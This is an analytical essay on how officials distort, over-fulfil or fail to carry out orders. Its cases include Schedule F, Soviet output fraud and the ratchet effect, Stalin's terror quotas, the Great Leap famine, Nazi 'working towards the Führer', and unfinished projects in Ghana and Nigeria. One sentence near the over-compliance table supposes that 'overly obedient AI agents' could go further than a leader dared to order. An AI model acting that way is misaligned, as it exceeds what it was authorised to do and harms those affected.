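Three unions and advocacy groups, along with a whistleblower organisation, had already sued, and most of their cases were on hold until the government moved somebody into the new category. They argue that the law allows exemptions only for jobs that really involve policy, and that the government cannot take away tenure without notice and a hearing. They also say that the personnel office ignored or misrepresented public comments on its rule, 94% of which opposed it. Bednar finds these arguments serious but expects the Supreme Court to be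 less receptive than the lower courts. *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026) reports that outsiders have had difficulty seeing exactly whom the order covers because the administration has published little about it.

### What the changes have done to compliance

Researchers have measured how the changes of 2025 affected morale, but not whether officials became more obedient. Fenizia and Makridis compared federal workers with similar state and local government workers, using a quarterly Gallup survey of about 20,000 Americans. By the second quarter of 2025, federal workers' job satisfaction had fallen by about 0.40 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. On a bell curve, that drop would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Satisfaction was still well below trend in early 2026.

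Democrats and independents reacted strongly and Republicans hardly at all, but Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to leave. The share of federal workers looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points in early 2025 and returned to normal later that year. These findings are a useful check on surveys like the Brazilian one, in which officials say they intend to leave. Because Democrats were no more likely to leave, the cuts made the workforce smaller without making it noticeably more Republican. If the procurement results apply more widely, the president now has about the same proportion of mismatched staff as before, and they are less motivated.

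The threat of dismissal probably deters some resistance, particularly open resistance, but it may also encourage secret resistance. O'Leary found that guerrilla government tends to grow when officials have fewer chances to object internally. Moynihan's *Federal government employees are not ok* cites a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, in which only one in four federal employees believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution. Employees in the new category have also lost an outside channel. Their whistleblower complaints used to go to an independent office, and Defense One (2026) reports that they now go to the top lawyer at their own agency. Officials who think their agency is breaking the law may therefore decide it is safer to talk to a reporter.

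## False reports and blocked reforms in the Soviet planned economy

Many Soviet factory managers lied to the government about their output, even though they could go to prison for it. The state owned almost the whole economy, so its orders covered matters as small as how many bricks one factory should make in a month. Moscow relied on the factories themselves to report whether they had carried out these orders.

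The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, set broad priorities. According to Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders*, Gosplan (the state planning commission) and the Ministry of Finance turned these into plans, but other bodies decided who got which materials. Ministries and local authorities then divided the plans' quotas among factories and farms. A factory could therefore receive a target from one office and depend on another for its steel.

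Each manager reported his output back up the same chain as a percentage of his plan, and his superiors added up these reports to produce their own. If a month's output was even one percentage point short, the director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary (Harrison 2010, *Forging Success*). The shortfall also hurt the ministry and the regional party boss, whose reputations depended on the same figures.

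### The ratchet

Managers also had a reason to hide good results. Suppose a factory can make 120 units in a good year and 110 in a bad one, when its suppliers fail to deliver as promised. Half of all years are bad. The factory's current plan is 100 units, and its director gets a bonus of 30% of his salary for meeting the plan, plus another 1% of his salary for every percent above it. If he reports output above the plan, the planners raise the next year's plan to match, and they never lower it.

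If the manager reports 120 in a good first year, he earns a bonus of 50% of his annual salary. But his plan then rises to 120, which he can meet only in good years, so his expected bonus in each later year drops to 15%. Over five years he can expect 50 + (4 × 15) = 110% of a year's salary. If he reports exactly 100 every year, he gets 5 × 30 = 150%. He is better off hiding the surplus, so the state never learns how much the factory can produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

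The planners would do better to take only half of the surplus. If they set the plan at 110 from the second year, the director could meet it even in bad years and would earn 50 + (4 × 30) = 170%, while the state would get 110 units a year instead of 100. But this works only if he believes the planners will stop at 110. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in Stalin's archives, describes officials who constantly revised or overrode their own rules, so he would have been unwise to count on them to stop there.

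The ratchet even affected how much managers exaggerated their output. In 16 of the fraud cases that Harrison studied, the files give the percentage of the plan that managers falsely claimed to have reached. The lowest was 100% and the median was 100.9%. Managers could just as easily have claimed 130%, and the rewards for beating the plan were generous, but they would then have had to match that output the next year.

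### How managers invented output

Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied it using two sets of secret files. One summarises 59 of the 160 trials that followed a government crackdown in 1946. The other contains 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that party investigators considered proven. Where the files give a figure, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

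Many managers counted the following month's output toward the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to complete. The regional party knew, but instead of telling Moscow it told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3% of its September plan, which it did not do until mid-October. The minister then congratulated it on winning third prize in a national production contest. The workers knew they had not earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

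Others delivered unfinished work. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof.

In the most elaborate frauds, the buyer took part too. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, to be shipped in the spring. The state purchasing office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton, or 680,000 roubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the factory towns of eastern Ukraine went without them. The farms therefore "bought back" the potatoes at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton, or 1.4 million roubles. They lost 720,000 roubles but met their plan on paper, and the purchasing office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the usual profit.

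A supplier's customers were the most likely to notice that goods had not arrived, so a manager usually needed their silence. Insiders could also expose him, but informers often suffered retaliation from colleagues and bosses. Harrison suspects that rings of three to five people hid fraud best, because surprisingly few of that size appear in the trials. The evidence is thin, since rings of that size were common in the party files. The number of managers who were never caught is also hard to estimate. Harrison argues that small frauds were vastly more common than the recorded ones, based partly on modern surveys in which scientists admit to minor misconduct far more often than to fabricating data.

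Punishment was mild for years, apart from a few severe months. From October 1946 to January 1947, the courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted and sentenced four to death. By the following summer, the trials had nearly stopped. Cases handled by the party involved much larger losses, averaging about 1.7 million roubles against 125,000 in the trials. Yet four out of five ended with a transfer to another job or something milder, and the penalty was unrelated to the size of the fraud.

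Leaders had reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and everyone had to break some rules to get anything made, so it was hard to tell a crook from a loyal manager in difficulty. The plan might also have been impossible, and admitting this would have embarrassed whoever had set it. A manager who lied usually faced a small chance of detection (p) and a penalty (F) no worse than a reprimand or a transfer, but one who reported a shortfall was certain to lose his bonus.

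### Why more inspectors did not help

Gregory and Harrison found that Stalin's letters are full of complaints about "paper fulfillment" and demands for committees to check that people had done what he ordered. When he made each of his associates responsible for part of the economy, they began to defend that part. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the party's campaign against disloyal managers, but he became the managers' protector after Stalin put him in charge of heavy industry. Subordinates also passed trivial decisions upward because they knew that anyone above them could reverse whatever they decided. Stalin wanted to delegate but ended up deciding far more than he wished, which Gregory and Harrison call the "dictator's curse".

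Hiring more inspectors could not solve the problem of false reports, because inspectors could be disloyal too. Markevich (2007) argues in *How Much Control is Enough?* that Stalin tried to get as much as he could from his inspectors, but was limited by their loyalty and by the risk of a "chaos of orders" from rival centres of power. Inspectors could intervene in the running of the places they checked, so each new agency gave factories another boss. Several times Stalin chose to keep the inspectorate small and encouraged informers, who cost less.

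Honest inspections can also bring leaders unwelcome news. In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev put independent quality inspectors into about 1,500 factories. They rejected so many goods that reported industrial output dipped and workers lost bonuses, and the government soon relaxed the inspections.

### Meat in Ryazan

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, wanted to overtake the United States in meat production. He chose Ryazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow, to set an example for other regions. Its party boss, Aleksei Larionov, had apparently tripled milk production in five years. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), the milk figures were inflated.

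Ryazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958. On 30 December that year its party conference pledged an already ambitious 75,000 tons for 1959. Three days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to raise the pledge to 150,000. Larionov agreed, and within a week *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had printed the new pledge on its front page.

By October 1959 the region did not have enough cattle left to reach the target. Larionov set up a "meat commission" that telephoned district party secretaries at four or six in the morning to demand more. On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered all 150,000 tons. An investigation the following year found out where they had come from:

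| Source of the meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's real deliveries | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on other markets, including shops in Moscow | 39,500 |
| Cattle left on farms for fattening, some counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that existed only on receipts | 16,800 |

These add up to 147,500 tons, and Gorlizki thinks the last figure is probably too low. Buying meat elsewhere was legal, though it added nothing to the country's supply. The fake receipts were riskier, because farms, shops, purchasing offices and accountants all had to give matching accounts. Shops sold meat back to the farms on paper, and the farms submitted it again as new.

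People at every level had reasons to keep up the deception. Farm managers and accountants were afraid of the district secretaries. The secretaries in the districts with the most fake receipts were Larionov's protégés, and he looked after them. When an inspector found irregularities in one of these districts, Larionov had him fired. Another official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev in April 1960 to ask where the meat was. His district secretary responded by calling a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunk and a degenerate. More than 60 local dignitaries then signed a statement calling him a slanderer.

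Moscow also had chances to find out. In October 1959 government statisticians became suspicious when about 26,000 tons appeared in ten days. They sent two officials to investigate, but the officials were recalled at Larionov's demand. Averkii Aristov, a senior party secretary who had protected Larionov, later said of one letter of denial, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" Khrushchev had publicly vouched for the campaign, so exposing it would also have discredited him.

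Larionov had promised 200,000 tons of meat for 1960, but the farms had slaughtered much of their breeding stock and owed almost 350 million roubles, largely because they had bought meat at high prices and sold it to the state at low ones. Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, the day before his expected dismissal. The party expelled five local officials, and nobody in Ryazan was prosecuted.

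Kometchikov describes a similar scandal in neighbouring Tula in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*. If several regions plan to buy their neighbours' meat, they cannot all succeed. Harrison argues that the lies probably did less harm than honest obedience would have, since Larionov could have met more of his target only by slaughtering even more of the herd. False reports can be far deadlier, as in China, where invented harvest figures contributed to the famine of 1959 to 1961.

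### Cotton in Uzbekistan

The Uzbek cotton affair lasted much longer, probably because the people involved made money from it. Moscow wanted Uzbekistan, which grew most Soviet cotton, to deliver about six million tons a year. Sharof Rashidov, who ran the republic from 1959 until his death in 1983, kept promising more cotton and repeatedly received medals from Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor.

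Farms that missed their targets bribed staff at the cotton-processing plants to sign for cotton that had never arrived. To account for the missing cotton, the plants wrote some of it off as waste, passed off poor cotton as better grades, and paid textile mills in Russia to accept wagons that were partly or completely empty. The state paid the normal price for the nonexistent cotton, and that money funded the bribes. In Ryazan, by contrast, the fraud had drained the farms until they could no longer hide their debts.

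Soviet investigators estimated that about 4.5 million tons of the cotton reported over roughly five years to 1983 did not exist, and that payments for it came to roughly 3 billion roubles. The false reports averaged about 900,000 tons a year, or 15% of a reported annual harvest of six million tons. Estimates vary, and local authorities spent much of the money on ordinary wages and building work rather than keeping it for themselves.

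The district official got his bonus and avoided a reprimand. Rashidov kept his standing in Moscow, and the planners could report that the country had enough cotton. Some officials in Moscow also took bribes. In 1988 a court sentenced Yuri Churbanov, Brezhnev's son-in-law and a former deputy interior minister, to 12 years in prison.

The investigation began in earnest only after Brezhnev died in 1982 and Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, replaced him. Courts convicted thousands of people, and the state executed the republic's former minister for cotton processing. But critics accused the chief investigators of forcing confessions through long detention and the arrest of relatives, so the false harvest reports are better established than the guilt of every person convicted. Many Uzbeks saw the case as Moscow punishing them for a fraud that Moscow's cotton targets had caused, and independent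 Uzbekistan restored Rashidov's reputation.

### Kosygin's reform and Gorbachev's

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had tried to change the incentives behind such frauds in 1965. His reform cut the number of compulsory targets for each factory from about 30 to nine. The main targets became sales and profit instead of gross output, so that factories would gain nothing from making goods nobody wanted. Factories could keep part of their profit for bonuses, housing and new equipment. The reform began with 43 factories in January 1966 and covered most of industry by 1970.

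The same reform brought back the powerful industrial ministries, which Khrushchev had replaced with regional councils. The ministries were supposed to leave factories alone, but they kept changing plans in the middle of the year and informally setting targets that the reform had abolished. They also took profits from successful factories to rescue failing ones and, as before the reform, raised the targets of factories that did well. In the early 1970s the government formally restored some of the old targets.

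Some bureaucrats surely sabotaged the reform to protect their jobs, but ministers also had a reason to keep interfering in their factories. Moscow still held each minister responsible for his industry's total output. A minister who let his factories follow their profits could expect trouble if the country then ran short of steel pipe. He faced a penalty for missing his output plan but not for ignoring the order to stop interfering, so he put the plan first.

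The reform would have had problems even if every ministry had obeyed it. The state still set prices, so a factory could make a high profit on something useless if its price was too high. Factories also had to get most of their materials from the state, so they could not spend their profits on what they needed. Factories that lost money did not close. In 1979, the economist Gertrude Schroeder called the many later adjustments a "treadmill" of reforms.

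Gorbachev tried again with a law on state enterprises that took effect in January 1988. Factories were to choose most of their own output, and the government would place "state orders" for the rest. Ministries responded by issuing state orders that often covered 90% or more of what a factory made, which looks like a clear case of officials distorting an order. Where the ministries did lose control, the result was in some ways worse. Factories gained more control over wages while prices stayed fixed. They raised pay much faster than output, and people found less and less in the shops to spend it on.

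Incoherence therefore explains more of the failure than obstruction does. Research in Stalin's archives strengthens this view. According to Gregory and Harrison, the first serious experiment with decentralising reform, in 1932, strongly resembled the later proposals and was "quickly frustrated". Stalin had far more power over his ministries than Kosygin or Gorbachev did, so a leader's weakness cannot be the whole explanation. He could not commit to financial discipline either, and kept bailing out the projects he cared about.

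### Fear and accurate figures

Stalin stopped the mass arrests of the Great Terror with a single memorandum, but he could not get accurate production figures by ordering them. Officials obeyed out of fear when their superiors could see what they were doing. In Ryazan, for example, frightened district secretaries got out of bed to send cattle to slaughter. But fear also gave officials a strong reason to lie about whatever their superiors could not easily check.

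Large frauds needed trust as well as fear. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region, whose party boss, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was even harsher than Larionov in Ryazan. Pcheliakov replaced the first secretaries of 40 of his 42 districts in 1954 and 1955, while Larionov kept 15 of his 18 closest district allies in their posts from 1956 to 1960. In 1959 officials in Kirov claimed less than 1,000 tons of meat on fake receipts, compared with 16,800 tons in Ryazan. Kirov's officials did not know one another well enough to risk lying together, and many of them hated Pcheliakov enough to report him.

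This comparison covers only two regions, and officials in Kirov also falsified their figures. Investigators found padding or deception in 19 of its 28 districts in 1960, after Pcheliakov had raised that year's pledge to 180,000 tons. His colleagues said afterwards that they could not have met the pledge even by slaughtering every animal they had. A ruler who keeps dismissing people may break up the groups that large frauds depend on, but officials will still distort their figures a little if they would lose their bonus or their job for reporting failure honestly.

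## Officials who did more than they were told: Stalin's terror, the Great Leap Forward and Nazi Germany

Fear led Soviet officials to report meat deliveries that never happened, but it also led some of them to carry out orders too thoroughly. In 1937 Moscow gave every region a limit on how many people it could shoot, and many regions asked for a higher one. Over-compliance of this kind creates an implementation gap in which officials do more than they were ordered to do.

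### Order No. 00447

On 2 July 1937 Stalin ordered regional bosses to submit lists of "enemies of the people", according to the Hoover Institution. His main targets were criminals and returning kulaks, the party's term for better-off peasants. Over the next four weeks Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), held conferences with his regional chiefs and met Stalin 15 times, Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain*. Ezhov issued Order No. 00447 on 30 July.

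The NKVD was to shoot the "most active" enemies and send the "less active but nonetheless hostile" ones to camps for eight to ten years, according to *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023). Panels of three officials, called troikas, would decide each case, and the operation was supposed to last four months. Every region had its own arrest limits, some of which appear in *Operational Order* (Ezhov, 1937) and others in The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*.

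| Original limits | Executions | Camp or prison |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow region | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Leningrad region | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 20,800 |
| Belorussia | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Prisoners already in NKVD camps | 10,000 | none |
| Whole country | 75,950 | 193,000 |

Regional chiefs could shoot fewer people than their limit without permission, but to shoot more they had to apply to Ezhov and give reasons. Early in the operation, the NKVD chief in Omsk asked to raise his execution limit from 1,000 to 8,000, and Stalin wrote his approval on the telegram.

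On 31 January 1938 the Politburo let 22 regions sentence another 57,200 people, 48,000 of them to death. It told all the other regions to finish by 15 February within their existing quotas, according to a document published by the Bukovsky Archive (2017). On 4 February the party committee in Gorky region telegraphed Stalin that its troika had finished its work and sentenced 9,600 people. It asked for 3,000 more executions, 2,000 more camp sentences and more time (Bukovsky Archive, *Great Terror in Gorky Region (4 Feb ’38, No 95/III)*, 2016).

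The operation lasted 16 months instead of four. By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 767,000 people, and the NKVD had shot 387,000 of them, according to The Dmitriev Affair. The number of executions was about five times the original limit, and the number of camp sentences was about twice the limit.

Some historians think regional officials drove this growth, and there is evidence that they were eager from the start. In July 1937 Nikita Khrushchev, then the party boss in Moscow, reported that 8,500 people there belonged in the first category. The order allowed his region 5,000. Regional chiefs also had good reason to be afraid, because one who found few enemies could seem to be protecting them.

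But Stalin started the operation, and his government approved the increases and decided when to stop. Ellman (2010), in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447*, examines how the regions affected the choice of victims, the limits and the deadlines, as well as killings that Moscow had not authorised. He concludes that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate, role". This seems right. Officials could do less without permission, and a leader worried about excess would not have approved request after request to do more. Local officials supplied much of the zeal and most of the names, but Moscow encouraged them.

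### Grain and careers in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and industrial output very quickly. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that official figures overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

Soviet officials had also invented harvests, but in China the state then demanded its share of the invented grain, so officials who had boasted of a huge surplus had to collect grain from farmers who had none to spare. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40%, while the harvest fell by 13%. If the state had taken 25 tons of a 100-ton harvest in 1957, it would have taken 35 tons of an 87-ton harvest in 1959, leaving farmers with 52 tons instead of 75. About 30 million people died in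 the famine that followed.

Some provinces suffered far more than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to explain this by provincial leaders' career prospects. They compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members. An alternate who became a full member gained much more status, power and privilege, whereas a full member had little chance of reaching the next level, the Politburo. Alternates therefore had more to gain by impressing Mao.

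Kung and Chen found that the excess grain taken by provinces was about 3% higher under alternates, and associated this with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. In a province of 30 million, that would be roughly 33,000 extra deaths. They reported that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the journal that published them warned that the article may contain errors in its indicators and in its description of some statistical models, which could make its core findings "unreliable". *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura – Expression of Concern* (American Political Science Review, 2023) states that the original data are unavailable. It refers readers to a 2014 article by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, which re-examined the career argument, and to a follow-up by Kung himself.

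The follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), compared leaders ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership, who should have been alike in most other ways. The difference in grain procurement between alternates and full members was three times as large near the cut-off as it was overall, as one would expect if officials squeezed farmers hardest when promotion was within reach. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so the comparison probably depends on a handful of men, and Kung also co-wrote the original study.

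He and Wu have better data and a different explanation, which is fear. In 1957 the party purged nearly half a million supposed "rightists", many of them local officials, and criticising its grain policy was one of the main reasons people were given that label. He and Wu found how many people were purged in each of 1,389 counties. They counted a county as over-extracting if the state left its people less than 165 kilograms of grain each for the year, which is barely enough to live on.

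A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to over-extract grain than one with 55, and its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand rather than 26. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. About a third of counties have no purge figures, probably because of censorship, but He and Wu found no sign that these counties had unusual death rates. If their estimate is right, the purge made the famine worse, but most of the deaths had other causes.

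One of those causes was the central government, which from 1958 set unrealistically high grain-yield targets for most counties, depending on their location. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, used the geographic boundaries between targets to estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. The studies use different methods, so their estimates are not strictly comparable, but this effect is much larger than the one He and Wu attribute to the purge. Some of what looks like excessive zeal among officials during the Great Leap was obedience to these targets.

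### How targets grow on the way down

Officials in the middle of a hierarchy often add a margin to whatever target they receive. Suppose the central government wants 100 tons of grain, and the province, prefecture, county and commune each add 10%. The province then asks for 110 tons, the prefecture for 121, the county for about 133 and the commune for about 146:

100 × 1.1^4 = 146.4

The final target is 46% above the original, although nobody has added more than a tenth. If each level adds 20%, the target more than doubles. Even a 46% increase can leave farmers without enough to eat. Suppose a village grows 100 tons and needs 70 to eat. It can spare 30, but the increase turns a demand for 30 into one for 44. The village keeps 56 tons, a fifth less than it needs.

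Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) documented this pattern in Chinese economic growth targets since 1986 in *Target Setting in Tournaments*. In 2011 the central government aimed for 8% growth. The average target was 11% among the 27 provinces they could compare with their cities, and 13.7% among the cities.

They explain it as a way for superiors to make their subordinates compete harder. In a simplified version of their model, a mayor's score is his city's growth minus the target, and his chance of promotion is his share of all the mayors' scores. Suppose one mayor achieves 12% growth and his only rival achieves 10%. With a target of 6%, their scores are 6 and 4, so the first mayor has a 60% chance of promotion. With a target of 9%, their scores are 3 and 1, and the first mayor's chance rises to 75%. A higher target makes the same difference in growth count for more, so both mayors have more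 reason to work.

If the target is too high, though, some officials give up. They give up at lower targets when they have many competitors, because each has a smaller chance of winning. China has 31 provinces, but a province has only ten or 11 cities on average, so in the model a provincial leader can push his mayors harder than the central government can push him. The data give this some support, as each additional economically important city in a province was associated with a five-year growth target about 0.13 percentage points lower.

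Li and colleagues found that Chinese city leaders who raised their own targets, a possible way to look loyal, were no more likely to win promotion. Their data cover 2003 to 2014, when promotion depended partly on measured growth. In 1958 Mao praised officials for harvests that did not exist, so a wild promise probably helped an official's career more then.

Central leaders can also weaken officials' incentive to exceed targets. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that growth would matter less in judging local leaders. The share of provinces with annual growth targets above the national one fell from 100% in 2012 to 84% in 2016, and a few provinces set theirs below it.

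### "Working towards the Führer"

Hitler gave his officials much less guidance than Stalin or Mao did. In *Working Towards the Führer*, Kershaw (1993) describes him as disliking reading documents, usually appearing shortly before lunch, and believing that many problems sorted themselves out if he left them alone. His cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October, the official who connected him to the ministries had to beg for an appointment; he had last given Hitler a detailed report in early September.

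Kershaw asked how the Nazi regime could become steadily more extreme when its leader issued so few clear orders. He found a clue in a routine speech from February 1934 by Werner Willikens, a senior official in the food ministry. Willikens complained that too many people waited for instructions. He said that Hitler could not order everything he wanted, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Those who guessed right, Willikens said, could expect their actions to receive legal approval later.

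Kershaw argues that the regime worked roughly this way. Officials, party bosses, doctors and businessmen proposed measures that fitted Hitler's known hatreds, and he approved the ones he liked. They did not all have to be believers. A shopkeeper who denounced a competitor as insufficiently "Aryan" also helped carry out Nazi policy.

Occupied Poland is Kershaw's clearest example. Hitler asked the regional party bosses there only to be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the neighbouring Warthegau, were rivals and competed to do it first. Forster registered hundreds of thousands of Poles as Germans with little check on their ancestry. Greiser chose expulsion and murder. He recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that 100,000 Jews in the Warthegau be killed, which Kershaw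 regards as the start of the "final solution" there.

In May 1942 Greiser also proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret, might cause unrest and would help enemy propaganda, and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser replied that there was no need, because Hitler had told him when they last discussed the Jews to proceed "according to my own judgement".

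The main objection to Kershaw is that he makes Hitler sound too passive. In *Working Towards the Führer*, a review of Kershaw's biography of Hitler, Longerich places the book largely in the "functionalist" school, which explains Nazi crimes more by rivalry within the regime than by a plan from the top. According to The Irish Times, Longerich's own later biography shows that the increasingly murderous policy in Poland followed Hitler's explicit instructions, and that most of the important initiatives in domestic politics came from him.

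The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Kershaw himself says that Hitler called for a brutal "racial struggle" in Poland without legal limits, and that he expressly approved the 1938 pogrom that Joseph Goebbels instigated. Hitler also personally authorised the killing of disabled and mentally ill people in Germany, in a few lines on his private notepaper. Doctors then rushed to nominate patients, and the programme had killed over 70,000 people by mid-1941. Greiser had wide discretion, but only because Hitler had given it to him and made clear what he should use it for.

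### When officials overshoot and when they stall

The model in which officials resist when c > p × F leaves out the rewards for doing too much. Let r be what an official expects to gain by going beyond his orders, whether promotion or safety, and let c now be the personal cost of the extra effort. Let e be the chance that someone punishes him for excess, and G the size of that punishment. He goes too far when

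r > c + e × G

Suppose r is 12, c is 3 and G is 100. If e is 0.1, the right side is 13 and he does only what he was told. If e is 0.01, the right side is 4 and he does more.

Rivalry raises r, because an official has to outdo his competitors. A visible measure of loyalty, such as the number of arrests or tons of grain, also raises it. In these cases c was also low, since the excess harmed other people rather than the officials. This may be why NKVD chiefs asked for higher limits while Soviet factory managers hid their spare capacity to avoid higher targets. A troika could sentence more people without evidence against them, whereas a factory needed steel to make more tanks.

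Vague goals encourage officials to do more than they were told because no one can say when an official has done enough. An order can be exact in some respects and still have this effect. Order No. 00447 contained exact numbers, but "anti-Soviet elements" could mean almost anyone.

The conditions for slow-walking are nearly the opposite.

| | Over-compliance is likelier when | Slow-walking is likelier when |
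|---|---|---|
| The goal | has no natural end | is a specific act that an official can put off |
| Other officials | compete to do the same job | cannot easily take over the job |
| The leader | can count what officials do | cannot tell an excuse from a real obstacle |
| Officials fear | punishment for doing too little | the consequences of acting at all |

Laird's 1970 excuse about the weather fits the right-hand column. Nixon had ordered a specific air strike, Laird's department controlled the aircraft, and Nixon could not easily check whether they could fly. A captured leader could avoid such excuses by expressing a vague wish and making officials compete to fulfil it. The officials, or overly obedient AI agents, might then go further than she had dared to order.

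A penalty for excess restrains officials only if they expect it when they act. In the summer of 1937, Ezhov's regional NKVD chiefs had much more reason to worry about shooting too few people than too many. In November 1938, Moscow abolished the troikas and blamed the NKVD for abuses that Moscow had approved. Ezhov was arrested the following year and executed in 1940.

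## When the state cannot do what it is told: public works and clinics in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Many governments cannot reliably finish a school or keep a clinic open, even when the president and the voters both want it. They lack state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions with the staff, money, information and reach it has. Mao's China had enough state capacity for officials to take grain from almost any village.

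In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the power to decide without negotiating with anyone outside the ruling group. Infrastructural power is the capacity to "penetrate civil society and implement policies across its territory", as *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) puts it. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other. An ancient emperor could have a courtier executed at will, but he had only a vague idea of how many people lived in a distant province. A modern democratic government may struggle to get a small tax rise through parliament, but it can then collect the tax from nearly every pay packet in the country.

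A rough test for telling incapacity from unwillingness is whether a large enough reward or penalty would get the job done. It would for an official who is stalling, but a nurse with no vaccine cannot vaccinate anyone, whatever happens to her pay. The answer can also depend on whose position you take. A minister cannot inspect anything if every inspector in the ministry prefers to stay at home, even though each inspector is only unwilling.

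### Half-built schools in Ghana

Ghana's district governments build schools, clinics, latrines and staff housing. Williams (2016) used the districts' own progress reports to assemble 14,246 yearly project records from 2011 to 2013 for *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, a draft of an article he published the following year. Most of the projects were small and simple, and the median one should have taken five months. After three years, 35.5% were still unfinished. Williams estimates that about a third of projects that start are never completed, and that these use 18.6% of the districts' capital spending. That is about $25 million a year, enough to build 667 three-room schools.

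To check whether the districts had exaggerated their progress, Williams visited sites and consulted other records. He found no systematic misreporting. His estimate of how many projects will never be finished is less certain, because he had only three years of data.

Ghanaian politicians had strong reasons to finish these buildings. Voters reward parties for them, and a margin of only 40,586 votes decided the 2008 presidential election. Even the president complained publicly about unfinished projects.

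Williams found that among districts' unfinished projects, underpaying the contractor by at least 10% was more than three times as common as overpaying by that much. If contractors were taking payment and walking away, as most people would probably guess, payments should have run ahead of the work. The finding does not rule out other kinds of corruption, such as inflated prices or bad concrete.

The evidence doesn't fit well with another theory, that politicians leave projects unfinished on purpose so that voters have to re-elect them to get the projects finished. If they did, completion rates should have dipped in 2012, an election year, but they barely changed. The median unfinished project was also 60% built, when a foundation would have given voters the same incentive and cost less.

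Williams's own explanation is that local politicians cannot keep their bargains with one another. Suppose a district can afford half a school a year, and three assembly members each want one. In the first year, two of them agree to build in the first member's village and then in the second's. In the second year, the third member offers the second a better deal, in which work starts on the second's school immediately and on the third's the year after. After three years the district has three half-built schools, though the same money could have finished one and built half of another.

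Williams tested this by comparing two funds that the same local politicians and officials spent. One came mainly from foreign donors, who required districts to budget for finishing old projects before starting new ones. The other came from the central government and had no such rule. After three years, districts had finished 78.5% of the donor-funded projects and 64.0% of the government-funded ones. When he compared similar projects in the same district and year, the gap in annual completion rates was 11 percentage points. The gap was about 17 points in districts that strongly supported the opposition and close to zero in the ruling party's strongholds, where the president's appointees had more reason to maintain local agreements.

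Projects were not randomly assigned to the two funds, but if differences between the projects explain the gap, they must also explain this political pattern. Direct control from the capital did not seem to help. The central government chose the projects and paid the contractors itself under a third fund, and only 44.8% of those projects were completed within three years.

The arithmetic resembles Oakland's. A six-room school may need five separate payments, and if each has a 92% chance of arriving, the chance of getting all five is 0.92^5, or about 66%. That is close to the share of projects Williams thinks are finished, although 92% is only a guess that happens to fit. Refusing a project before it starts wastes very little, but if the fourth payment doesn't arrive, the district is left with a mostly built school that no one can use.

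### Autonomy and monitoring in the Nigerian civil service

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) uses independent engineering assessments of about 4,700 Nigerian government projects. *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) compares the Nigerian results with those from Ghana's central ministries, which mostly handle training, policy and administration rather than building.

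| Projects | Number | Never started | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, all | 4,721 | 38% | 31% |
| Nigeria, boreholes | 1,348 | 44% | 37% |
| Nigeria, dams | 624 | 79% | 10% |
| Nigeria, research | 122 | 11% | 52% |
| Ghana's ministries, all | 3,628 | 21% | 34% |

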